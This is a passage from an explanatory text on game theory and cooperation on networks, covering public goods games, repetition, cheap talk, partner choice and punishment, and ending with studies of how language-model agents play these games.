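| Total paid by a contributing hub | 21 | 1 |
| Hub's loss from contributing, after its own share of the returns | 5.93 | 0.28 |
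| Gain to the hub from each contact who contributes | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Contributing contacts needed for a contributing hub to earn more than a free-riding contact | 10 | 1 |

Splitting the stake halves what each contact gives the hub, but it divides the hub's own loss by 21. A contributing hub therefore needs only one contributing contact, instead of ten, before its free-riding contacts have a reason to copy it. Once they start copying it, the hub earns more, as cooperating hubs did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

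Splitting one stake across its games lets the hub set an example without giving up much, but the hub also contributes very little. If all 21 players contribute, their combined net gain is 30.5 when each pays a full stake in every game, and 10.5 when each splits one stake across their games. A larger share of contributors therefore doesn't necessarily produce a larger public good.

In other simulations that Perc and colleagues review, contributors also did better under rules that were generous to hubs, such as when those with few contacts contributed the most or when hubs received the largest share of each pot. They did much worse when contributions rose with the number of contacts. Contributors also did worse when hubs were linked to each other, and better when hubs were linked mainly to players with few contacts, which is the opposite of what happened in the pairwise games.

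### Groups that are not neighbourhoods

Real groups rarely consist of one person and everyone that person knows. A scientist may have written papers with 50 colleagues, but never with all 50 at once. In *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Romance and colleagues (2010) therefore simulated the public goods game on records of who wrote which papers, treating each paper's authors as a group. They compared this with the usual method, which builds groups only from the links between co-authors.

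The two methods can produce very different groups. In an example with six people and four real groups, one person has worked with all the others. Building groups from the links gives six groups, including one that contains all six people, who never all worked together. In the simulations, contributors did better in the real groups, whichever rule set their stakes. In further simulations, contributing was harder to sustain in larger groups.

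A hypergraph is a network whose links can each join a whole group. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, point out that the usual model is already a hypergraph, but a special one with as many groups as players, in which a player with many contacts always hosts a large group. The groups also overlap heavily, and Peña and Rochat found that overlap is an important reason why contributors survive.

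Part of the apparent effect of hubs may therefore come from how the model builds its groups. Later work by Gómez-Gardeñes and others supports this. When they kept the groups the same and varied only how unevenly people were spread across them, the groups mattered more for cooperation than the presence of hubs did.

Peña and Rochat also varied whom players could copy. In the usual model, Dev plays in a group with Ben but can copy only Cleo. When players could copy anyone they played with, contributors did slightly better on rings but worse on scale-free networks.

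The hub with 20 contacts suggests a reason for the second result. In the usual model, each contact can copy only the hub. If players can copy anyone in their groups, each contact has 20 people to choose from, so she looks at the hub only one time in 20. She looks at the hub more often if the model gives more weight to people she meets often or in small groups. In the simulations, both kinds of weighting restored some of the lost cooperation.

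### When a neighbour's contribution replaces one's own

Economists have studied a different kind of public good on networks, in which a contribution benefits only the contributor and her direct contacts. For example, someone who has researched which washing machine to buy can tell her friends, who then have little reason to do the same research. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) model such goods in *Public goods in networks*, with players who choose their best reply rather than copying each other.

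In the version that Goyal (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Networks*, sets out, player i chooses an effort s_i and receives

f(s_i + total effort of her contacts) − c·s_i

where c is the cost of a unit of effort. The function f rises more and more slowly, so there is a level of effort ŝ at which one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. A player makes up the difference between ŝ and what her contacts provide, and does nothing if they already provide ŝ or more. If ŝ is ten hours of research and her friends have done four, she does six.

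Suppose a centre is linked to five leaves, which have no other links. If the centre does ten hours, the leaves do nothing, so the centre gets no help and keeps doing ten. If each leaf does ten hours, the centre does nothing and the leaves keep working. There is no equilibrium in between. If everyone did five hours, each leaf would have the ten it wants, but the centre would have 25 from the leaves alone and would stop. Each leaf would then have to do all ten hours itself.

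Every network has at least one equilibrium in which some players provide the good and the rest contribute nothing. We can find one by going through the players in any order and making each a provider unless she is already linked to a provider. Starting with the centre of the star makes the centre the only provider, while starting with a leaf makes all five leaves providers.

The total cost is much lower when the centre provides the good than when the leaves do. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) uses a simpler version in which a player gets 1 if she or any contact provides the good, and providing it costs c, which is less than 1. With a cost of 0.4, the six players in the star earn 5.6 in total if the centre provides and 4 if the leaves do. Bramoullé and Kranton likewise find that specialisation can benefit the group as a whole when the providers have links to many others.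 The centre itself, however, earns only 0.6 when it provides, compared with 1 when the leaves do.

### Why this is closer to Snowdrift

For two linked players with a cost of 0.4, the payoffs are R = 0.6, T = 1, P = 0 and S = 0.6. Greed is 0.4 and fear is −0.6, so the game has greed but no fear, as in Snowdrift. It differs from Snowdrift only in that R equals S, because a second provider adds nothing. The problem is who should provide, and whether more people than necessary will.

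This depends on the good being worth its cost to a single person. If it cost 1.5 to provide, nobody in the star would provide it, even though a good provided by the centre would be worth a total of 6 to the six players.

In the star, players who choose their best replies keep the good in supply, whereas copying ends it. The effects are reversed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where best replies lead everyone to defect and copying can sustain cooperation. When the centre of the star provides, it earns 0.6 and sees leaves earning 1. If it copies them, nobody provides the good and everyone gets 0. Copying can't then bring the good back, because no provider is left to copy.

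Actions are strategic substitutes when more effort by one player lowers what her contacts gain from their own effort, and strategic complements when it raises that gain. Research that friends can share is a substitute. Stag hunting is a complement, since a hunter gains more from it when more of her contacts do it. The linear public goods game is neither, because a player's return on her own contribution doesn't depend on what anyone else contributes.

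If one player starts hunting stag, her contacts become more inclined to do the same, and so do their contacts. When efforts are substitutes, her contacts do less when she does more, and their other contacts then have to do more. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) describes this alternating effect, in which more effort by one player lowers another's effort along paths with an odd number of links and raises it along paths with an even number.

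In *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours show that the equilibria of such games depend on a single number, the lowest eigenvalue of the table that records who is linked to whom. This number measures how strongly the alternating reactions build up. It is about −2.24 for the star with five leaves, because the leaves all react to the centre in the same direction and their reactions add up. It is −1 for six people who are all linked to each other, because their reactions partly cancel out.

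### How more links can do harm

A new link gives people access to more of the good but reduces their reason to provide it. If two strangers have each been providing the good and then become friends, one of them can stop, and both will still have the good with half the total effort.

Other links are harmful. Galeotti and colleagues consider two separate stars with five leaves each, in which only the two centres provide the good. The twelve players earn 12 − 2c in total. If the centres become linked, at least one stops providing because it can now rely on the other. The leaves of a centre that stops must then provide the good themselves.

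| Links between the two stars | Providers | Total payoff | With c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | both centres | 12 − 2c | 11.2 |
| Between the centres | one centre and the other's five leaves | 12 − 6c | 9.6 |
| Between the centres | all ten leaves | 12 − 10c | 8 |
| Between one centre and a leaf of the other | both centres, as before | 12 − 2c | 11.2 |

The harm comes from linking two people whom many others rely on. Extra links elsewhere might do nothing or even help, so the number of links in a network is a poor guide to how well it supplies this kind of good.

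Galeotti and colleagues also look at players who know how many contacts they will have but not who they will be, such as someone deciding whether to get a flu vaccination before winter. Suppose providing the good costs 0.4 and each contact provides it with probability 0.3. If a player with k contacts doesn't provide the good, she goes without it with probability 0.7ᵏ, so she should provide it if that probability is above 0.4. It is 0.49 with two contacts, so she provides the good, but 0.34 with three, so she relies on them instead.

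In this model, well-connected players contribute less and earn more. In the scale-free simulations, by contrast, hubs that contributed spread contribution because others copied them. If everyone comes to expect their contacts to be better connected, a player with a given number of contacts contributes at least as much as before. But a randomly chosen contact is less likely to contribute, because fewer people have so few contacts that they need to provide the good themselves.

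### People in networked public goods games

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether the shape of a network affects how much people contribute. They ran 113 experiments with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They used 40 of these to check their method, and found that contributions closely matched those in an earlier laboratory study and that halving the pay per point made little difference.

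In the network experiments, 24 players each had five contacts and played ten rounds. In every round a player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Her return depended only on her own contribution and those of her five contacts, so people two steps away did not directly affect her payoff, whereas in the overlapping-group model they do. After each round she saw what each contact had contributed, but not what they had earned.

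The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with 100 per cent clustering, to a random network with 9 per cent. Players saw only their own five contacts, so all the networks looked the same to them. If people contribute when others do, tight groups of contributors might encourage each other and keep contributions up.

Suri and Watts found no sign of this in 23 experiments. Contributions fell over the ten rounds in much the same way on every network, with no significant difference in any round. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the biggest one about 17 per cent of the time.

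They also re-examined Cassar's finding that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was lowest on small-world networks. The gap in cooperation between the networks was about as large in the first 20 rounds as at the end, which suggests that some groups started out more cooperative. In Cassar's own analysis, the effects of clustering and distance were no longer significant once she controlled for differences between sessions.

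To find out why the network made so little difference, Suri and Watts ran 30 experiments in which a computer secretly played four of the 24 positions, contributing either all 10 points or nothing in every round. On almost all the networks, every person was connected to exactly one computer player. People contributed more when the computer players contributed and less when they didn't, so they were conditional cooperators. But the effect was about as large on the random network as in the separate groups, which had more than ten times as many triangles. Triangles made people's contributions more alike, but were as likely to lower them as to raise them.

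A simple calculation shows why the arrangement may hardly matter. Suppose every player has five contacts and gives a fixed amount plus a fixed fraction of those contacts' average contribution in the previous round. Each contribution then counts towards five of these averages, so the average contribution in the next round depends only on the average in this one, whatever the network looks like. If everyone behaved like the average player in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, contributions would fall at the same rate on all five networks. Real people differ, so this holds only roughly. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player's best reply changes abruptly at the tipping point, so it matters a great deal whether stag hunters are next to each other or scattered.

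In the final 20 experiments, Suri and Watts placed four computer players that always contributed everything in two adjacent pairs. Some people now had two of them as contacts, while others had none. People two steps away from a computer player contributed slightly less than players in the same positions had without any computer players, so there was no sign that generosity spread beyond direct contacts.

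Fischbacher and Gächter's average player responds too weakly to her contacts for a change in giving to spread far. Suppose everyone has five contacts, and one of hers gives 10 tokens more. The average contribution among her contacts rises by 2 tokens, and she gives 0.425 more for each of those, or 0.85 in total. That raises the average for each of her other contacts by only 0.17, so they each give 0.07 more.

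People with two fully contributing computer players as contacts gave more than people with none, but less than people with only one. Suri and Watts think that too much generosity invites free-riding. If so, one generous contact encouraged people to give, but a second led them to give less and rely on others' contributions, even though the payoffs gave them the same incentive to free-ride in every case.

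## Changing the game: repetition, talk, choice of partners and sanctions

Suri and Watts's networks made little difference to contributions, and free-riding was equally profitable on all of them. Players can also change the game itself by repeating it, choosing partners or punishing free-riders, all of which alter what a player earns by defecting. Talking beforehand doesn't change the payoffs, but it can change what players expect of each other. A player's best choice in a Stag Hunt depends on those expectations, but they should make no difference in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

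### Repetition

In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes argues with a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would gain by it. Skyrms takes Hobbes to mean that the Foole has misjudged which game he is playing. If other people refuse to cooperate with a known cheat, the Foole gains once by cheating but loses the benefits of their cooperation later.

Skyrms illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. After every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another, so a pair plays 2.5 rounds on average. He allows only two strategies, Always Defect and Trigger. A Trigger player cooperates until her partner defects, and defects from then on.

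Two Trigger players each earn 3 a round, or 7.5 in total, and two players who always defect each earn 2 a round, or 5 in total. When a Trigger player meets someone who always defects, the Trigger player earns 1 in the first round and the defector earns 4. Both then earn 2 a round for an expected 1.5 further rounds, which brings their totals to 4 and 7.

Against a Trigger player, defecting now yields 7 and playing Trigger yields 7.5, so greed is now negative. Fear is still 1, because a Trigger player who meets a defector gets 4 but would have got 5 by defecting from the start. The choice between the two strategies is therefore a Stag Hunt with a tipping point of 2/3.

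With these payoffs, the tipping point is (1 − w)/w, where w is the chance of another round. Fear stays the same however long the game lasts, because a defector can exploit a Trigger player only once. But the reward for keeping a cooperative partner grows with the number of rounds.

| Chance of another round | Two Trigger players | Trigger against Always Defect | Always Defect against Trigger | Two who always defect | Tipping point |
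|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 | none (still a Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 19 | 22 | 20 | 1/9 |

The game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma if w is below 0.5, and Trigger becomes risk-dominant once w is above 2/3. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into the problem of the Stag Hunt without solving it. That problem can be quite small, since at w = 0.9 a player should cooperate if she thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that her partner is a Trigger player.

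Allowing more strategies makes cooperation less secure. In a population of Trigger players, someone who always cooperates earns as much as everyone else, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. When w is 0.6, Always Defect exploits them by earning 10 against each one, and once they make up more than a sixth of the population, a defector earns more than a Trigger player. When w is 0.9, this threshold rises to four ninths.

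Two Trigger players also never recover from a mistake. If each makes a mistake in 5 per cent of rounds, they have only a 36 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without a mistake. Players using the more forgiving win-stay, lose-shift strategy cooperate if both made the same choice in the last round and defect otherwise. After a single mistake, both defect once and then go back to cooperating.

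But one round of punishment may be too little. With Skyrms's payoffs, someone who always defects against a win-stay, lose-shift player earns 4 and 2 in alternate rounds. That averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 4 comes first, so always defecting does slightly better no matter how likely another round is.

Repetition is also weaker in groups, because a player who stops contributing in response to a free-rider also hurts the other contributors. Take the earlier public goods game with five players and r = 3, and suppose there is again a 60 per cent chance of another round. If the players split the game into separate two-person games, Trigger does better than Always Defect once 13 per cent of the population uses it. If they play as a group and Trigger players contribute until anyone free-rides, a Trigger player does better than a defector only when all four of the others use Trigger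 too, and the tipping point rises to 60 per cent. With ten players and the same r, it is 85 per cent.

Group members can use less brittle strategies than this. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, considered every strategy that depends only on how many people contributed in the last round, of which there are 128 for a group of five. In a model population of 100 whose members made mistakes 5 per cent of the time, the most successful strategy was to contribute if everyone or no one had contributed in the last round, and to free-ride otherwise. In a group of two, this strategy is win-stay, lose-shift.

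All-or-none players recover quickly from mistakes, and they exploit players who always contribute, which keeps those players from becoming common by chance. Against players who always free-ride, they can spread only once they exceed a critical share of the population, so the repeated game is again a kind of Stag Hunt. However, the conditions favoured all-or-none players. Groups played 25 rounds on average, and r was 85 per cent of the group size, so a player who contributed lost only 15 per cent of her stake. Unanimity also becomes rarer as groups grow. At a 5 per cent error rate, ten people who all mean to contribute will all do so in only 60 per cent of rounds.

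### Talk before play

With Skyrms's original payoffs for the Stag Hunt, a hunter needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that her partner will hunt stag before she does the same. A promise from him might give her that confidence, even if making it has no direct effect on his payoff and nobody can enforce it. Economists call such promises cheap talk.

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) uses two tests by Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin for whether a promise should be believed. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it and acted on it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma fails both tests. The speaker does better by defecting whatever the listener does, and wants the listener to cooperate whether or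 not the promise is true.

In the Stag Hunt, a promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects his partner to hunt stag wants to do so as well. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that it may not be self-signalling. In his example, a hunter who chooses stag gets 9 if his partner does too and 0 if his partner hunts hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 8 if his partner hunts stag and 7 if both hunt hare. Someone who plans to hunt hare therefore gains 1 if he can persuade his partner to hunt stag, so he too will promise to hunt stag. Aumann argued that because everyone has a reason to make the promise, it conveys nothing about what they will do.

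The objection doesn't apply when a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, because a hare hunter then gains nothing by lying. A small difference between T and P, which hardly matters when players can't talk, could therefore determine whether they should believe each other when they can. Aumann's argument helped change Harsanyi's mind about payoff dominance.

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment with a Stag Hunt in which a hare was always worth 800 and a share of a stag 1,000. In the second half of the experiment, no pairs hunted stag together when they couldn't communicate, 53 per cent did when one player could announce a choice beforehand, and 90 per cent did when both could.

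Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, changed the value of a hare to 900 if the other player hunted stag and 700 if the other player hunted hare. This gave even players who planned to hunt hare a reason to announce stag. Players announced stag 81 per cent of the time but hunted it only 42 per cent of the time, while those who couldn't talk hunted it 19 per cent of the time. Even when both players had announced stag, only half of their choices were stag, compared with 96 per cent when Clark and colleagues reran the game in which a hare was always worth 800. These results support Aumann, although talk still helped somewhat.

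*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reported a much more favourable result. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds with changing partners, and in each pair one player told the other in writing what she intended to do. The three Stag Hunts they played had the feature Aumann had criticised, and their tipping points were between 67 and 88 per cent. The study also included a Prisoner's Dilemma and a version of the Stag Hunt in which the sender had to choose her action before writing the message.

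| Game and order of events | Senders who announced cooperation | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag Hunt, message before choice | 95% | 86% |
| Stag Hunt, choice before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 2% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, senders who had announced cooperation cooperated only about one time in ten, which shows that the students did not feel bound by what they had written. In the Stag Hunt, senders kept their word 94 per cent of the time, probably because they expected the other player to believe them, which made stag the better choice.

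Farrell had suggested that the order of events would matter. A sender who promises to hunt stag before choosing can be swayed by her own promise, since she now expects her partner to hunt stag. If she has already chosen hare, the promise can only mislead. When senders chose before sending their messages, groups varied widely. Some almost always hunted stag and others almost never did, and a cautious statistical test could not distinguish these groups from groups without messages.

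Charness also repeated Clark and colleagues' game with his own method, and 84 per cent of pairs hunted stag. The payoffs alone therefore don't explain why talk worked less well in their experiment. Both of their players sent messages, which may have made each message harder to interpret, and their participants came from a different population. The experiments show that the weakness Aumann identified in promises is real but doesn't always make them useless.

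Talk can also raise cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, contrary to the theory. Duffy and Feltovich had people play ten rounds of each game with a new partner every time. One-way messages raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 22 to 40 per cent. In the Stag Hunt, they raised the share of pairs who made the same choice from 51 to 84 per cent. People who announced cooperation then cooperated 92 per cent of the time in the Stag Hunt but only 51 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma declined over the ten rounds even with messages.

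The incentives to defect were much weaker in this Prisoner's Dilemma than in Charness's, which may explain why people were more willing to keep their promises. Divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, greed was 0.33 and fear was 1, compared with 1.5 and 3 in Charness's game.

Duffy and Feltovich also showed some players what their partner had done with someone else in the previous round, instead of giving them a message. This raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 40 per cent, as messages did. Past actions predicted a partner's next choice better than promises did in that game, but promises were the better predictor in the Stag Hunt.

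Communication can help larger groups too, particularly when many people have to contribute. In *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum*, Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015) modelled groups that only sometimes needed to act together. Players could send a costly signal and base their decision on what most of the group had signalled. Useful signals evolved even though free-riders could share the benefits, as long as signalling cost little compared with contributing. These signals became more common as the provision point rose, which also makes the game more like a pure Stag Hunt.

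### Choosing partners

A stag hunter who keeps meeting hare hunters could look for someone else to hunt with. Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle modelled this with a small group in which some members hunt stag and others hunt hare. The members meet at random at first, but each becomes more likely to return to partners with whom she has earned high payoffs.

Suppose a stag hunter gives each of nine partners a weight of 1 and chooses among them in proportion to their weights. If she catches a stag with one of them, she adds her payoff of 4 to that partner's weight, and her chance of choosing him next time rises from 11 to 38 per cent. A failed hunt with a hare hunter adds nothing, so stag hunters learn to choose each other. Hare hunters earn the same with anyone, but they also end up together, probably because stag hunters stop choosing them.

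Once the groups have separated, stag hunters earn 4 and hare hunters earn 3. If players occasionally copy whoever is doing best, everyone gradually switches to stag. If they choose the best reply to their last partner, the two groups stay separate. Copying leads to stag only if players change partners quickly compared with how often they change strategy. If they change strategy too soon, stag hunters are still meeting many hare hunters and doing poorly, so the group is likely to settle on hare.

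Pemantle and Skyrms (2004), in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, studied this sorting among players who gradually forget old payoffs. Small, stable cliques always form eventually, but how long they take depends so strongly on the rate of forgetting that the final state may be a poor guide to what anyone would observe.

Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, simulated 1,000 players who could change partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. On each turn, a player either compared her payoff with a contact's and possibly copied his strategy, or considered replacing a contact. She was more likely to drop contacts who had served her badly, and she usually found new ones through mutual acquaintances.

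In one of their Stag Hunts, the tipping point was one half, and half the players started out hunting stag. Players had ten contacts each on average. When they used 20 per cent of their turns to reconsider contacts, the final share of stag hunters was about half, averaged over many runs. When they used 50 or 80 per cent, everyone ended up hunting stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, more frequent changes of partner also increased cooperation, but cooperation survived only in a small part of the range of payoffs and became rarer when players had more contacts. Each run of this game ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting.

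Whether cooperation spreads when players choose their partners depends partly on how a model lets them choose. Perc and Szolnoki (2009) warn in *Coevolutionary games* that cooperation will unsurprisingly spread if cooperators link only to cooperators and defectors only to defectors. Pestelacci and colleagues avoid this problem because defectors in their model also prefer cooperators as partners. But their players still know how well each contact has treated them, and strangers may not know this about each other.

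Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, let participants in a game of cooperation change their contacts. Nearly 800 volunteers played in groups of 20 to 30, according to the Harvard Gazette (2011). When participants could change contacts often, cooperation stayed high. They tended to drop defectors and link to cooperators, so defecting left a player with fewer future partners. Dropping a contact also hurts only that person, whereas withholding a contribution hurts the whole group.

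Easy movement can help defectors as well. In Skyrms's Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector who found a new cooperator every round would earn 4 per round, while cooperators who stayed together would each earn 3. Choice of partners protects cooperators only if they can recognise defectors or defectors have trouble finding new victims. It also does little for a public good such as clean air, from which nobody can exclude a free-rider.

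### Punishment and the option to stay out

When people can't get away from a free-rider, they may be able to punish him. In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Gächter published in 2000, groups of four played a linear public goods game with the same payoffs as in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had given and could then buy punishment points, each of which reduced another player's earnings by 10 per cent. In groups that stayed together, about four in five players contributed all their tokens in the last round with punishment, while about half contributed nothing in the last round without it.

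Punishment can turn free-riding into a problem with two stable outcomes. In the game with five players and r = 3, a free-rider saves 0.4 by not contributing. Suppose that some people contribute and also fine every free-rider in their group 0.3, at a cost to themselves of 0.1 per fine, and that everyone else free-rides. If a share x of the population punishes, a punisher's average payoff minus a free-rider's is

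−0.4 + 4x × 0.3 − 4(1 − x) × 0.1 = 1.6x − 0.8

The tipping point is therefore 50 per cent. When punishers are common, a free-rider loses up to 1.2 in fines to save 0.4. When punishers are rare, each has to fine nearly everybody and achieves little. Punishment also lowers the group's total earnings. In a group of three punishers and two free-riders, the six fines reduce the total from 6 to 3.6.

Fining free-riders creates another public goods problem. Everyone benefits if free-riders start to contribute, but only the punishers bear the cost of fining them, so people who contribute without punishing earn more than those who do both. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call this a second-order social dilemma. When no free-riders are left, the two kinds of contributor earn the same, and punishers can become rare by chance. In the example, free-riding becomes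 profitable again once fewer than a third of the contributors punish.

Traulsen and Hauert describe a model in which punishment survives because people can stay out of the game. Abstainers get a small fixed payoff, which is more than they would get in a group of free-riders but less than in a group of contributors. Without punishment, the population cycles as free-riders replace contributors, abstainers replace free-riders, and contributors can then start again in small groups. When copying is reliable and new strategies rarely appear, the population spends half its time abstaining, a quarter contributing and a quarter free-riding.

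Adding punishers changes this, because they have a chance to establish themselves whenever most people abstain. Once they have, only contributors who don't punish can replace them, which takes a long time. A population of 92 spends 94 per cent of its time with everyone punishing. If nobody can abstain, the population ends up free-riding, because these contributors eventually replace the punishers, who then cannot return.

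This model leaves out punishment of people who contribute. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that such antisocial punishment was common in some of the 16 cities where they ran a public goods experiment. In several of them, the option to punish did not raise contributions noticeably. In the example with fines, if free-riders fine punishers on the same terms as punishers fine them, the tipping point rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

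## How language-model agents play the three games in pairs and small groups

Researchers have repeated many of these experiments with language-model agents in place of people. The agents play for points. Each agent receives a prompt that describes the rules and payoffs, then makes a choice. In a repeated game, each new prompt adds the players' earlier choices, and the agent has no other information about previous rounds.

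### Free-riding by reasoning models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether agents would pay to reward contributors or punish free-riders. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joined a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The group's pot grew by a factor of 1.6 and its members shared it equally. A contributed token therefore returned 0.8 tokens to the contributor in a group of two, but only 0.23 in a group of all seven.

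Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens on each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. An agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and spent nothing on sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed. The agents saw what each of the others had contributed and earned, but the researchers changed their labels every round, so no agent could build up a reputation.

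The first four models in the table answer directly, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer | Joined the group with sanctions | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
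| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment destroys four. With o3-mini on its high setting, contributions alone would have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens per round, but punishment reduced their earnings below what they would have had if nobody had contributed.

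Only the two o1 models free-rode in about half or more of their choices. On its low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly gave about half its tokens every round, whatever happened. Its average contribution rose with the reasoning setting, which doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation. But the high setting and o1-preview had only one run each. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else about OpenAI's training could explain the difference. Still, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found the same contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini when they changed the game's parameters and presented it as a story.

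The experiment dates from early 2025, and a later comparison found that reasoning did not generally reduce cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation, including four Prisoner's Dilemmas and three public goods games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 39 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 29 per cent of the time without it and 27 per cent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 37 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for its V3 model. But these averages cover several kinds of game, and none of the ten let agents join a group with sanctions, so the comparison doesn't directly repeat the original experiment.

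Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used a simpler public goods game. Three agents played ten rounds, saw the full history and knew when the game would end. In each round an agent could put 10 points into a pot that was multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9. A contributor got back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 of those points, so free-riding was always dominant, though at the highest factor it gained an agent only a third of a point per round.

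The researchers ran each version ten times in English and ten times in Vietnamese. Across this game and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they found that cooperation depended on the incentives and gave way to defection towards the end, much as it does among people. The language of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. All three have newer successors, and it is unclear whether those respond to language in the same way. The Prisoner's Dilemma results are also hard to interpret because the text describes Option A as defection, but the payoff table gives two players who both choose it the reward for mutual cooperation.

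### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of its evidence comes from 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as often as a typical person. But newer models mostly defected when *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in single-round games with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Eight of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, defected almost every time. The other, GPT-4o from 2024, switched between cooperating and defecting.

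The models Affonso tested played each Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds with the same partner and knew when the game would end. Random letters stood for the two choices, so the prompt did not describe either as cooperation. Across the ten games that measured cooperation, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how four of the models responded to their partners and what they did in the last two rounds.

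| Model | Cooperated after partner cooperated | Cooperated after partner defected | Cooperated in round 9 | Cooperated in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 3% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 1.5% | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

The first three models mostly answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so a partner does well to cooperate with them until near the end. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 then defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate, while Claude Opus 4.6 plays as before. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, or may simply not reason backwards from the last round.

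The range from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent partly reflects a difference in opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other large models played only against scripted strategies, with one trial for each, while the sixteen mostly cheaper models also played each other. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate less often if it meets more defectors. The difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, though, because that model defected even when its partner had just cooperated.

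A low cooperation rate isn't always a failure. In the harshest of Affonso's four Prisoner's Dilemmas, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 points and the cooperator gets 0, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Two players who take turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points per round, more than they would get from steady cooperation.

### Telling agents how similar their partner is

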